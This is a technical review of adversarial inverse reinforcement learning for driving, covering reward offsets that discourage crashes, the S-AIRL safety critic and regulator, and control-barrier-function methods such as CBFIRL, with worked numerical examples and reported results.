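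Konstantinidis and colleagues also added random noise to the expert's actions when training the discriminator, with the same standard deviation as the policy's own. A policy has to vary its actions during training in order to explore, and the recorded actions contain much less of this jitter, so the discriminator can use it to tell the two apart. In the processed data, for instance, a stationary vehicle has an acceleration and a steering angle of exactly zero, values that a policy drawing its actions from a normal distribution will almost never produce. With the noise added, the discriminator has to rely on differences in driving. This also raises the average reward, because the discriminator distinguishes the policy from the expert less easily.

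In an earlier study, *Learning Human-like Driving Policies from Real Interactive Driving Scenes*, Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues (2022) trained policies on the INTERACTION recordings without constraining the discriminator. They used the same log-odds reward, bounded to prevent infinite values. They found that the discriminator became too accurate too quickly and that the reward got stuck at a negative value, about −18.4 given their bound. Adding a constant of 5 would raise it only to −13.4, so crashing would still earn a higher return than driving on.

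A larger constant would reward survival but wouldn't restore the lost guidance, since every action would still receive the same reward. Koeberle and colleagues instead limited how much information about its input the discriminator could use. At roundabouts, GAIL had a collision rate of 41%. Adding a collision penalty and a bonus for forward movement reduced it to 37%, and limiting the discriminator as well reduced it to 31%.

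### Why a better discriminator means weaker survival

The effect of a fixed constant c depends on the discriminator. Suppose one discriminator gives the learner's actions a 20% probability of being human. The log-odds are −1.39, and adding c = 5 makes the reward 3.61 per step. A sharper discriminator gives the same actions 2%, and the reward falls to 1.11. At a discount factor of 0.95, an immediate crash loses about 72 points of discounted reward in the first case and 22 in the second. If the probability falls below about 0.7%, the reward is negative and crashing again gives a higher return than continuing to drive.

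This matters when researchers compare models, because a network that is better at recognising human driving would produce policies with less reason to stay on the road. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, a paper from December, replaced the constant with an offset that they recalculate in every training epoch n:

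c(n) = r_target − r_mean(n).

Here r_mean is the average log-odds reward over the learner's driving in that epoch, and r_target is the average the designer wants. With a target of 9 and a mean of −2, the offset is 11. If a stronger discriminator lowers the mean to −4, the offset rises to 13, which keeps the average reward at 9. If the learner improves until the discriminator can't distinguish it from the expert, the mean approaches 0 and the offset falls towards 9. The discriminator still influences the policy, because the offset doesn't change the differences in reward between actions.

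Each epoch covers about 880 road users for up to 50 steps, so the average is taken over tens of thousands of decisions, which should keep it stable. A single car's reward is less reliable because the car's behaviour depends heavily on the cars around it. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* gives this dependence as one reason discriminator feedback is noisy in traffic with many learners.

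The offset rises when the discriminator recognises the learner more easily, so even a policy that never crashes would raise it by braking in an unnatural rhythm. The December paper kept the noise on the expert's actions, so its experiments used both corrections.

### Fewer collisions, at some cost in realism

Konstantinidis and colleagues used two sets of drone recordings. The first, INTERACTION, has 38,255 trajectories. The second, licensed from the company DeepScenario, covers similar kinds of road and has 88,540 trajectories from 8 locations. About 44% of the DeepScenario trajectories belong to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The simulations lasted ten seconds, and the reported figures are averages over seven training runs.

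The best test of the offset uses GraphAIRL, an earlier model by the same group that represents the scene from each car's viewpoint. Konstantinidis and colleagues trained it once with c = 5 and once with the adaptive offset. Final displacement error is the distance between a simulated road user and its real counterpart after ten seconds. The collision rates below are for vehicles hitting other vehicles.

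| Test data | Offset | Collision rate | Off-track rate | Final displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | fixed, 5 | 1.38% | 0.36% | 8.51 m |
| INTERACTION | adaptive | 0.70% | 0.30% | 9.05 m |
| DeepScenario | fixed, 5 | 1.09% | 0.70% | 7.86 m |
| DeepScenario | adaptive | 0.67% | 0.61% | 7.79 m |

The adaptive offset halved the collision rate on INTERACTION and cut it by more than a third on DeepScenario. On INTERACTION, but not on DeepScenario, the cars drove noticeably further from the real trajectories, by about half a metre, although the runs varied by nearly that much. On DeepScenario the displacement error hardly changed, and the rate of collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users fell from 0.79% to 0.42%.

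It isn't clear that the improvement came from adapting the offset. With c = 5, the average reward is below 5 as long as the discriminator usually recognises the learner. The adaptive version had a target of 33 on INTERACTION and 9 on DeepScenario. Konstantinidis and colleagues therefore compared a small incentive to survive with a much larger one, but did not test a fixed constant of similar size. A fixed constant of 35 might have done as well for a single model. The advantage of adapting the offset is that the incentive stays the same when the discriminator changes.

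The December paper's new model also used the adaptive offset. It describes each vehicle and each piece of road in its own coordinate frame, and lets all cars share these descriptions. On INTERACTION, it had a collision rate of 0.38%, an off-track rate of 0.30% and a displacement error of 8.34 metres. A behaviour-cloned version of the same network had a collision rate of 13.98%, an off-track rate of 9.65% and a displacement error of 10.28 metres. Cars that kept their speed and direction collided 22.59% of the time. The recorded drivers had an off-track rate of 0.51%, which was worse than the new model's. The recorded drivers also had a worse off-track rate than the model on DeepScenario, and Konstantinidis and colleagues attributed that result mainly to errors in the recordings' annotation.

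A test on unfamiliar data separates the effect of the offset from that of the new scene representation. Konstantinidis and colleagues trained the models on DeepScenario, which comes mostly from Germany, and tested them on INTERACTION, which also covers China and the United States. GraphAIRL collided 5.54% of the time with the fixed constant and 3.24% with the adaptive offset. A simpler network with the adaptive offset collided 6.47% of the time, compared with 0.51% for the new model. Most of the robustness in new places therefore came from the scene representation.

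To choose the targets, Konstantinidis and colleagues tried every odd number from 1 to 39. Higher targets generally reduced collisions and off-track driving, with most of the improvement coming from increases at the low end of the range. The displacement error also fell at first, because cars that stay on the road stay closer to the real ones, but it rose again at higher targets. On DeepScenario the rise began above a target of 9, so they chose 9. On INTERACTION they chose 33.

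The final models were selected by a score that divides the root mean squared displacement error by one minus the collision and off-track rates. This score gives collisions very little weight: if GraphAIRL's fixed-constant version had no collisions on INTERACTION and the same displacement error, its score would improve by only about 1.4%. The adaptive version had half the collisions but scored slightly worse, at 12.94 against 12.49 (lower is better). A designer who cared mainly about safety would choose the adaptive version.

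### What the offset teaches about danger

A little algebra shows what the constant does. If a drive ends after T steps, the offset has added

c + γc + … + γ^(T−1)·c = c/(1−γ) − γ^T · c/(1−γ).

The first term on the right is the same for every drive, so it cannot affect which policy is best. The second is a penalty of c/(1−γ), applied when the drive ends, so the offset is equivalent to a hand-set termination penalty. With c = 5 and γ = 0.95, adding 5 points to the reward at each step is equivalent to subtracting 100 points when the drive ends.

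The constant can change the best policy because a car stops receiving it after a crash. The rising displacement error at high targets suggests that this happened. Konstantinidis and colleagues say that the constant promotes survival without changing the optimal behaviour with respect to the discriminator, which would be correct if a crashed car continued to receive it.

The offset contains no information about which situations are dangerous. It discourages collisions only because the simulator ends the drive when one occurs. If simulated cars could pass through one another and drive on, every drive would receive the same total offset and the policy would learn nothing from it. Because collisions do end the drive, an action that leads to a crash two seconds later incurs about 60% of the full penalty, at five decisions a second. The policy can therefore learn to keep its distance even though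 the reward has no distance term.

But the policy learns nothing about severity. A head-on collision, a scrape and a wheel over the edge of the road all carry the same penalty, and a near miss carries none. The target also fixes how much unnatural driving the policy will accept to avoid a risk. With a target average reward of 33, continuing is worth about 660 points, so a 10% risk of crashing lowers the expected reward by 66. An action that the discriminator rates as 5% likely to be human earns about 3 points less than one it rates at 50%, so the policy could take about twenty such actions to avoid that risk and still gain reward overall. At a target of 9, it could take about six. The recordings affect this trade-off only through the designer's choice of the target that works best on validation data.

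In *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*, Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues (2025) found a related drawback of an explicit collision loss on German motorway recordings. In one of their best models, the loss reduced collisions from 0.39% to 0.17%, but off-road driving rose from 0.59% to 2.28% and the average displacement from 0.93 to 1.47 metres. The offset, by contrast, penalises collisions and off-track driving equally, which may be why both fell in the December paper.

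An agent can learn a surprising amount from a reward just for surviving. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot whose episode ended when it fell into a bad pose. They used an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so the reward was a positive constant. Without any demonstrations, the robot reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behaviour cloning.

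The offset can also teach the wrong behaviour. In one of Jena and colleagues' grid worlds, both lava and the goal ended the episode. Learners with all-positive rewards avoided both and always ran until the time limit. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) describe a simulated lander with a supervisor who stops it when it descends too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid being stopped stayed away from the ground altogether. They point out that many policies can avoid every stop, so some other criterion is needed to choose among them. In the driver models, the discriminator provides that criterion. Neither driving paper reports a run with the discriminator switched off, which would have measured how well the offset works alone.

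The same problem could affect cars that reach their destination. In the February study, the simulator also removed vehicles at the end of their assigned route. If the training algorithm treated that as an ordinary termination, arriving carried the same penalty as crashing, and training would have encouraged the cars to delay their arrival. The evidence that this happened is weak. The simulated cars did brake slightly more than the real ones, but Konstantinidis and colleagues attribute this to the zeros recorded for standing vehicles. In their all-way stop example, one simulated car waited less time than its real counterpart.

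Kostrikov and colleagues proposed a different remedy, in which the discriminator learns a reward for the state after an episode ends instead of leaving it at zero. If experts never end a drive by crashing, the learned reward for that ending should be low. But the method uses a single end state, so it has trouble distinguishing a crash from an arrival. In the lava world, the learner reached the goal in 76% of episodes with this method, compared with 97% with the plain log-odds reward. The penalty may also fade or drift once the learner stops crashing, because it comes from the discriminator.

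The offset avoids that last problem because it doesn't depend on recent crashes, so the incentive to survive remains after the policy has become safe. But it helps only the policy trained with it. The offset is not part of the recovered reward f, so a planner given f would lack the offset's crash penalty. A new policy trained on f in another city would need its own offset and a simulator that ends the drive at a crash.

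## S-AIRL: a safety critic, a changed discriminator and a penalised reward

In *Safety-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Highway Autonomous Driving*, Li, Wagner and Wang (2021) tried to include an estimate of danger in the reward, which a constant offset cannot do. They argue that IRL is more prone to unsafe behaviour than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it can infer the importance of safety only from the expert's demonstrations.

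S-AIRL makes three additions to AIRL. First, a separate network called the safety critic learns to estimate how safe the future will be after a given action. Second, the discriminator uses this estimate. Third, an extra term in the discriminator's loss, called the regulator, keeps the recovered reward from being high for risky actions.

### What a safety critic estimates

In reinforcement learning, a critic is a network that estimates the total future reward after a given action in a given state. A safety critic estimates future failures instead. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues introduced the form of safety critic that S-AIRL builds on. They wanted robots to make their mistakes where failure does little harm, such as in a simulator, and then learn new tasks with few further failures.

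Let I(s) equal 1 if state s is a failure, such as a collision, and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the episode. For a given policy, the critic's value is

Q_fail(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q_fail(s′,a′)],

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there and γ is a discount factor. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value at one moment through the value at the next. Training shrinks the squared difference between the two sides over many recorded steps.

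A collision has the value 1. With γ = 0.95, an action that leads straight into a collision has the value 0.95, and an action that makes one unavoidable two steps later has the value 0.90. At five decisions a second, a crash that is certain to happen in two seconds gives 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A classifier trained to label single states could not detect this danger in advance, because no collision has happened yet two seconds before the crash.

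Because of the discount, the value is not quite a probability. A 63% chance of crashing at the next step also gives 0.60. Raising γ to 0.99 would increase the value of the certain crash to 0.90, but the critic would then have to learn from events further in the future.

Li's project page for *safe adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (S-AIRL)* describes the critic's output as a safety probability, so high values are good. In the notation above, this corresponds to q(s,a) = 1 − Q_fail(s,a).

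The value also depends on which policy drives after the first action. Suppose the car eases off the accelerator behind a slower vehicle. A careful driver would keep slowing down and almost never crash, but a random policy might speed up again and crash 40% of the time. A critic trained on the random policy's drives would give this cautious action a poor value. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that critics can become too pessimistic in this way, but they still need drives that contain failures, because a critic cannot learn to predict failures without examples of them.

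They addressed this by letting the critic restrict the policy that supplies the critic's training data. The restricted policy drops every action whose estimated failure value exceeds a threshold ε and rescales the other probabilities. For example, if a policy follows the car ahead with probability 0.7, changes lane with probability 0.2 and drops back with probability 0.1, and the critic rejects the lane change, the restricted policy follows with probability 0.875 and drops back with probability 0.125. The critic and an exploring policy train together this way before the robot starts its real task.

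Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, a four-legged robot and a five-fingered hand, but not on any task involving traffic. They report faster learning and substantially fewer falls and dropped objects than with earlier methods.

### A braking rule from a control barrier function

S-AIRL replaces part of this procedure with a formula from control theory. A control barrier function (CBF), written h, assigns a number to each state. *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function* (2022), which learns such a function from data instead of assuming one, gives three conditions that h must meet:

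- h(s) ≥ 0 in every state where a drive can start
- h(s) < 0 in every dangerous state
- whenever h(s) ≥ 0, the policy's next action satisfies [h(s′) − h(s)]/Δt + α(h(s)) ≥ 0

Here Δt is the length of a time step and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The third condition limits how fast h may fall. The limit tightens as h approaches zero, and once h reaches zero it may not fall at all, so a car that starts in the safe region and always obeys the condition stays there.

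Suppose the controlled car drives at 30 m/s behind a leader at 25 m/s, with a gap of 47 metres. A simple barrier requires a time gap of 1.5 seconds:

h = gap − 1.5 · speed = 47 − 1.5 · 30 = 2 metres.

The gap shrinks by 5 metres every second because of the difference in speed. If the car accelerates at a, the required gap also grows by 1.5a metres per second. The rate of change of h is therefore −5 − 1.5a. With α(h) = h, h may fall no faster than h per second, which is 2 metres per second here:

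−5 − 1.5a ≥ −2, so a ≤ −2.

The car must brake at 2 m/s² or more. The same calculation at other gaps, with both speeds unchanged, gives:

| Gap | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 15 m | +6.7 m/s² |
| 50 m | 5 m | 0 |
| 47 m | 2 m | −2.0 m/s² |
| 45 m | 0 | −3.3 m/s² |

At 60 metres the rule hardly restricts an ordinary car. At 50 metres it forbids speeding up, and at shorter distances it requires steadily harder braking.

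Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance to the vehicle in front, is one of the main automotive uses that *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes. Practical barriers are usually more complex than a fixed time gap. For an automated truck, *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses a minimum distance that depends on the speeds of both vehicles, the squares of those speeds and their product. The squared terms account for braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed.

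The guarantee covers only cars that start with h ≥ 0. If another driver cuts in 30 metres ahead at 25 m/s, h immediately drops to −15. Applying the formula anyway would require braking at 13.3 m/s², more than a car's tyres can usually deliver.

The accelerations in the table are acceptable at one instant, but may not be if held for a whole time step. If the car at 60 metres held +6.7 m/s² for a full second, it would reach 36.7 m/s with a gap of 51.7 metres, and h would be −3.3. The condition containing s′ prevents this by checking h at the end of the step, which limits the acceleration to 5 m/s² for a one-second step. But it works only if the program can predict s′ accurately. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) examines how update frequency affects safety in a cruise controller that updates its command at intervals.

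### How the barrier guides the critic's training

Li and colleagues use the barrier while collecting the critic's training data. They say this brings knowledge of the vehicle's dynamics into the sampling "without training an additional guiding policy". On the project page, Li adds that it makes exploration more thorough.

The likely mechanism is a change to Srinivasan and colleagues' restricted policy. Their restriction relies on the critic, which knows nothing at the start of training. A barrier condition is a formula, so it can reject actions correctly from the first step. As a reconstruction, the data-collecting policy would be

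π_CBF(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) if the action satisfies the barrier condition, and 0 otherwise.

The barrier can't reject every dangerous action, because the critic needs some to learn from. One workable scheme lets the car take an arbitrary first action and applies the barrier from then on. The critic then learns whether a careful driver could still recover from that first action.

If the car with the 47-metre gap accelerates at 2 m/s² for a fifth of a second, its speed rises to 30.4 m/s, the gap shrinks to just under 46 metres and h is 0.36. The barrier then requires braking at about 3.4 m/s², which is easy, so the acceleration was unwise but harmless and q should be near 1. If the car were instead 40 metres from a stationary queue with no free lane beside it, every action would lead to a crash, because the car would need 56 metres to stop even when braking at 8 m/s². In that case, q should be low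 for all actions.

The critic trains on what happens in the simulator, so it can cover situations that the barrier leaves out, such as a neighbouring vehicle changing lane during the manoeuvre. It also gives a graded value, whereas the barrier condition only accepts or rejects an action.

Another way to combine a safety critic with a barrier is to score each action by the barrier condition. In *Certificated Actor-Critic* (2025), an action that satisfies the condition scores zero, so a total of zero from a given state means that the policy stays safe from there on. The critic can then learn from every violation rather than only from crashes. *ConBaT* (2023) instead trains a safety critic that serves as the barrier. Li and colleagues refer to the sampling process, which suggests that S-AIRL's barrier affects which drives the critic learns from, though it could also affect the scoring.

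### The critic as an input to the discriminator

The trained critic next becomes part of the discriminator, so that safety counts when the discriminator separates the expert's driving from the learner's. Li calls it a "safety feature", which suggests an extra input to the network. A reconstruction of the discriminator is then

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a,q)) / (exp(f(s,a,q)) + π(a|s)), with q = q(s,a).

Only the input to f has changed from ordinary AIRL.

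The new input, q, can help f learn from less data, although in principle it adds no information. The critic computes q from the state and action, which f already receives, so a large enough network with enough data could learn to compute it without the critic. Without q, f has to learn separately that cutting in ahead of a fast car, tailgating and swerving towards an occupied lane all distinguish the learner from the expert. Because q is low for all three, examples of tailgating can also lower f for a dangerous lane change. Wang and colleagues gave their discriminator fixed penalties for events the simulator detects, but a critic can lower the reward seconds before any event occurs.

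The shared input should also reduce the drift in f after the learner stops crashing. As long as the learner still takes some low-q actions, these keep f low for the low-q actions it no longer takes.

This protection fades as the learner's behaviour approaches the expert's. Suppose q is below 0.95 for 1% of the expert's actions and 10% of the learner's. If the discriminator's only input is whether q is below 0.95, the best estimate of the probability that such an action is the expert's is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10) = 0.09. The policy's reward for the action is log(0.01/0.10) = −2.30. The reward rises to −0.69 when the learner's share falls to 2%, and to zero when it falls to 1%.

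So the discriminator pushes the learner to take risks as rarely as the expert does, but no more rarely. The same limit applied to augmented AIRL, because the result Fu and colleagues derived for successful training holds whatever inputs the network uses.

### The regulator

The regulator breaks this limit by making the discriminator's loss depend on something other than telling the two drivers apart. Li and colleagues describe its purpose as preventing the recovered reward from assigning high values to risky behaviour. Li calls it "safety critic-based" in a résumé, *Fangjian Li resume 2022*, and places it within the discriminator network in the abstract of a later talk, *Highway Driving Policy Learning Algorithms with the Awareness of the Driver*. A reconstruction that fits these descriptions is

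L_total = L + λ · E_π[(1 − q(s,a)) · max(0, f(s,a,q) − b)],

where L is AIRL's usual cross-entropy loss, λ sets the regulator's strength and b is a floor below which the regulator stops pushing. If q is near 1, the extra term almost vanishes. If q is low, training can reduce the loss by lowering f.

The effect is easiest to see in a single decision with no later consequences. Suppose the expert makes a close lane change 30% of the time and stays in lane otherwise. The critic gives the lane change a q of 0.2 and staying a q of 1. Let e and p be the probabilities that the expert and the learner make the lane change. In ordinary AIRL, the expert's examples push f up with strength e(1 − D) and the learner's examples push it down with strength pD. Training settles where the two balance. The regulator adds a downward push of λ(1 − q)p, which gives

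e(1 − D) = pD + λ(1 − q)p.

With λ = 0.5, the factor λ(1 − q) is 0.4. If the learner already matches the expert, e and p are both 0.3, and the solution is D = 0.30, compared with 0.50 in ordinary AIRL. The policy's reward for the lane change is log(0.30/0.70) = −0.85, so the learner starts to change lane less often. The policy settles when both actions earn the same reward, which happens when it changes lane about 19% of the time.

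A stronger regulator moves the learner further from the expert. The learner makes the lane change 13% of the time with λ = 1 and about 4% of the time with λ = 5. The regulator barely affects a sound lane change with a q of 0.98, which the learner would still make 29.6% of the time at λ = 0.5. By setting λ, the designer therefore chooses how much imitation to give up for safety, and the right value can't be determined from the expert's data or the critic.

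The regulator's effect also depends on the data over which it averages. In the formula above, these are the learner's own drives, so the regulator no longer constrains f for an action once the learner stops taking it, and the old problem of leftover values in f would return. But the regulator needs no label for whether an action came from the expert or the learner, so it could also run on the critic's training drives. These contain many dangerous actions, and the regulator would then keep f low for those actions however safe the policy became. The project page does not specify which data the regulator uses, though this may be the method's most important detail for someone who wants to reuse the reward.

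The regulator relies on the critic to identify risky actions. If it used only a crash indicator, it would lower f only at the moment of impact. The regulator could work without the second part of S-AIRL, in which the discriminator receives q as an input, but f would then have to learn from the raw state which actions the regulator was penalising. A critic that isn't connected to the discriminator could still block actions during driving, as in Srinivasan and colleagues' method. This would protect the policy without changing the recovered reward.

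*SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) uses a safety critic more simply, in ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward. It multiplies the reward by the estimated probability of staying safe, so a reward of 10 becomes 5 for an action that is safe half the time. This reduction can be too small. In one of the paper's examples, an action that breaks the safety limit half the time still has an advantage of 40 after the multiplication, down from 90. *SCPO* therefore raises the probability to a higher power, which reduces the reward of risky actions further.

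Multiplying the reward by a safety probability would fail for AIRL, whose rewards are often negative. With a probability of 0.2, a reward of −4 would become −0.8, making the risky action more attractive. Mhamed and Gu assume all rewards are positive. An additive loss term such as the regulator works for rewards of either sign.

### A 32.6% reduction on a simulated highway

Li and colleagues tested S-AIRL in highway-env, a highway driving simulator. Two standard models control the surrounding cars. The intelligent driver model (IDM) sets each car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. MOBIL determines lane changes by comparing the driver's gain with the loss to nearby cars, and rules out any change that would force the car behind in the new lane to brake too hard.

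Li and colleagues report that S-AIRL reduced the collision rate by 32.6% compared with AIRL, with the same imitation performance. Li's project page lists the reduction as 30%, which is probably the same result rounded. Neither source includes the two collision rates or makes clear whether the reduction is relative or in percentage points.

The 32.6% figure is probably a relative reduction, such as a fall from 10% to 6.7% or from 1% to 0.67%. If it were in percentage points, plain AIRL would have to crash in at least 32.6% of episodes. That is possible, since Koeberle and colleagues' GAIL policies crashed even more often at roundabouts, but it is less likely on a highway, which is an easier setting.

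Without the collision rates, it is harder to judge how reliable the result is, because the number of test episodes needed depends on them. Detecting a fall from 10% to 6.7% with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 1,100 episodes per method, while detecting a fall from 1% to 0.67% takes about 12,000. On either reading, S-AIRL still crashed, and a relative cut of 32.6% leaves about two thirds of AIRL's collisions.

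Equal imitation performance is welcome, but it is weak evidence that safety improved without making imitation worse. If measures of imitation barely change when the car crashes, they could also miss a change in the few risky moments when the regulator acts.

The project page lists an ablation called "SAIRL/Reg", which is S-AIRL without the regulator, but gives no collision rate for it. That rate would help separate the effects of the two additions. If it were close to full S-AIRL's, most of the benefit would come from the critic's input to the discriminator, and if it were close to AIRL's, most would come from the regulator. Based on the argument about the expert's own risk level, the regulator probably matters most late in training, once the learner is nearly as careful as the expert.

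Plain AIRL is also an easy baseline to beat. Konstantinidis and colleagues later halved the collision rate of one of their models by changing only the constant offset. This remedy is much simpler, though they tested it in different traffic. A comparison with a plain crash penalty would show whether the critic and barrier are worth their extra complexity.

Li also compared the methods' driving behind four cars travelling side by side. If the four cars fill the road, the right response is to slow down and follow. A policy that has learned mainly to keep up its speed would have trouble here, so the scene is a sensible check. But it is only one scene, and the surrounding cars obey the same rules in every run, whereas human drivers misjudge gaps and drift out of their lanes.

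In a separate project, Li trained a safety critic to account for careless and aggressive drivers nearby. Li modelled each encounter as a zero-sum game, in which the other driver's gain is the controlled car's loss, and first trained the critic on recordings of human driving. In a talk, Li described this as a way to handle rare cases that ordinary simulation misses. S-AIRL's reported tests don't cover such drivers.

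### Errors in the critic and in the car's model

S-AIRL uses its critic in both the discriminator's input and the regulator, so one mistake affects both. If the critic misses a danger, the regulator applies no penalty and the discriminator receives the action marked as safe. The discriminator can still learn from the learner's crashes that the action is bad, as in plain AIRL, but it has to do so despite the critic's incorrect input.

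False alarms are likely to be much more common than misses because most driving is safe. Suppose 0.1% of actions are dangerous, and the critic gives low values to 90% of the dangerous actions and 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it gives low values to 90 dangerous ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 96% of the low values are mistakes. Each false alarm pushes f down for an action that the expert may have used for a good reason, so the learner becomes more hesitant than the expert without becoming safer.

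The barrier's role in training can cause a subtler error. If the critic learns from drives in which the barrier takes over after the first action, its value estimates how safe that action is when a careful driver follows it, and the AIRL learner may not be careful. Suppose the barrier's driver recovers from a close approach 99% of the time and a half-trained learner only 80% of the time. The critic gives the approach a value near 0.99, so the regulator barely penalises it, even though this learner would crash in one case out of five. A substantial penalty comes only later, when the critic marks actions from which no driver could recover.

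The barrier also relies on assumptions about the vehicle. In the braking example, the car responds to the brake at once. With a delay of half a second, the gap closes by another 2.5 metres before the car begins to slow, and h falls from 2 to −0.5. The car then leaves the safe region even though it obeyed the rule. Udatha, Lyu and Dolan (2022) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions for Ramp Merging* that barrier functions need a good approximation of the car's model. The paper uses probabilistic barriers to allow for uncertainty in that model.

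A wrong model does less direct harm in S-AIRL than in a system whose barrier controls the car, because S-AIRL's barrier only shapes the critic's training data and the simulator still records crashes correctly. If the barrier brakes too late, some of its recoveries fail and the critic's values drop accordingly. The error is serious when the simulator shares it. If both model the brakes as instant, the critic learns that late braking works, and no test in the same simulator can reveal the error.

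A fixed time gap is also a crude definition of danger. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of highway merging, where drivers can merge closer together in slow, dense traffic and good weather but need more room at speed or in bad weather. A barrier of 1.5 seconds would be too strict in the first case and possibly too lax in the second. Where it is too strict, the barrier's driver holds back when a human would merge, so the critic gets few examples of how a close merge normally turns out.

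### What the regulator hides about the expert

After training with a regulator, f no longer estimates what the expert valued. In the earlier example, the expert made a close lane change 30% of the time. Ordinary AIRL would learn an f of log 0.30 = −1.20 for it. With the regulator at λ = 0.5, f settles at about −1.83. An engineer who reads only the final reward can't tell whether the lower value came from an expert who disliked the lane change or a critic that rated it unsafe.

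Whether this matters depends on how the reward is used. A traffic simulator needs drivers who take human risks, and a regulated reward would make them too cautious. In a car's own controller, the regulator is meant to make the car depart from the expert's behaviour, which is fine if the critic is right. But the expert may have had information that the critic lacks. A human driver who accepts a short gap may have seen the other driver slow down and wave. If the state contains only positions and speeds, the critic will rate the gap as risky and the regulator will penalise a sensible decision.

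To see where the regulator changed the result, an engineer could train a second time with λ = 0 and inspect the situations where the two rewards disagree. The comparison would be noisy, because two runs of adversarial training can disagree for other reasons, and it would double the training computation. It also would not show which reward was right.

The reported collision rate also doesn't show whether the regulator worked as intended, because the regulator is meant to shape the reward and the collision rate measures the policy. If a new policy trained on the frozen f still needed the critic to stay safe, the reward would have captured little of the critic's safety information.

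In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (July 2026) combine the imitation reward and the barrier by restricting IRL to rewards that are themselves control barrier functions. They learn the function from observations of the expert, without safety labels, so nobody has to specify a time gap or a vehicle-specific formula. They report that it still worked in unsafe states absent from the expert data, and that it was safer than standard IRL methods in a simulated navigation task. The restriction removes the conflict between two separate terms, but a reward that must also be a barrier is less able to represent the expert's other priorities, such as comfort or progress. Navigation in a simple environment tests this limitation less severely than merging into highway traffic would.

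## CBFIRL and SECURE: a learned barrier that corrects the policy

S-AIRL uses a hand-written barrier, such as a minimum time gap, and its regulator changes the recovered reward. A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology instead learned the barrier from examples and used it to correct the policy. *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function* (Yang, Chen and Gombolay, 2022) introduced the group's first method, CBFIRL, which penalises the policy during training for actions that break the barrier's rule. The group's 2024 method, SECURE, checks each action just before the robot carries it out.

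### Learning about danger without a crash

A neural network needs examples of both safe and dangerous states to learn a control barrier function h, which is non-negative in safe states and negative in dangerous ones. Yang, Chen and Gombolay assume that every state in the demonstrations is safe, so safe examples are easy to get. Dangerous examples are harder to get because crashing cars to collect them would be unsafe.

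They therefore collect "potentially dangerous" states, which the agent must pass through to reach a truly dangerous one. These states form a ring around each obstacle. If h is negative throughout the ring and the policy never lets h fall below zero, the car cannot reach the obstacle. A demonstrator could supply such states safely, for instance by placing the car close to an obstacle. In the experiments, a program collected 1,024 states in which the agent was closer to an obstacle than a set threshold.

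The network then trains on the barrier loss:

L_barrier = Σ_safe max(−h(s), 0) + Σ_near max(h(s), 0).

The first sum runs over the demonstrated states and the second over the near-danger states. A demonstrated state with h = −0.2 adds 0.2 to the loss, a near-danger state with h = 0.5 adds 0.5, and a state with the right sign adds nothing. A useless network that outputs zero everywhere would also have a loss of zero. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since a heatmap of the trained h shows negative values around the obstacles.

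A more serious weakness is that the program chose the near-danger states by distance alone. Suppose the learned h is the distance to the ring in metres, and may fall by at most h per second. A car 5 metres from the ring and approaching at 10 m/s would have to slow to 5 m/s at once to stay within that limit. Braking at 8 m/s² slows it by only 0.8 m/s in a tenth of a second, so no available action meets the limit. A proper barrier would already have been low at this speed. But fast approaches from outside the ring are not among the near-danger states, so the barrier loss does not train the network to mark them as dangerous.

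### The penalty on the policy

CBFIRL first trains AIRL until it converges, and then continues with an additional loss on the policy:

L_derivative = Σ max(−[h(s′) − h(s)]/Δt − λh(s), 0).

The sum runs over visited states with h(s) ≥ 0, and λ sets how fast h may fall without penalty. With h = 0.5, λ = 1 and steps of 0.1 seconds, that limit is 0.5 per second. An action that lowers h to 0.42 makes it fall at 0.8 per second, so the penalty is 0.3. A gentler action that lowers h to 0.46 stays within the limit and incurs no penalty.

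The policy minimises L_policy + w · L_derivative, where L_policy is the negative of AIRL's expected reward and w is the weight on safety. Yang, Chen and Gombolay give no values for w or λ, so readers can't tell how strongly the barrier influenced the policy relative to imitation.

The sum leaves out states with h below zero, so the penalty disappears once the car is inside the ring, and only AIRL's reward can steer it out again. The penalty also accounts for each action's effect on only the next state. Reinforcement learning would propagate a crash penalty in the reward back to earlier decisions, whereas the derivative loss relies on h to signal danger early enough.

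### Why the recovered reward keeps its faults

The derivative loss updates the policy but not the reward network f. In the earlier single-decision example, the expert made a close lane change 30% of the time. Suppose the barrier penalty reduces the learner's probability of making that lane change to p. The best discriminator then outputs 0.3/(0.3 + p) for the lane change, and AIRL's formula for D gives exp(f) = 0.3. So f is log 0.3 = −1.20 for any p, the same as without a barrier. S-AIRL's regulator, in the version reconstructed earlier, lowered f to −1.83.

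Over whole drives, the penalty could even make the reward worse. If it keeps the learner out of places that the expert visits, a discriminator that is still training will associate those places with the expert and raise f there. A learner that crashes less also gives the discriminator fewer crashes to learn from. To train a new policy on f, an engineer would have to keep h and apply the derivative loss again.

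CBFIRL keeps safety information in h, where an engineer can inspect or replace it, whereas the regulator mixes that information into the reward.

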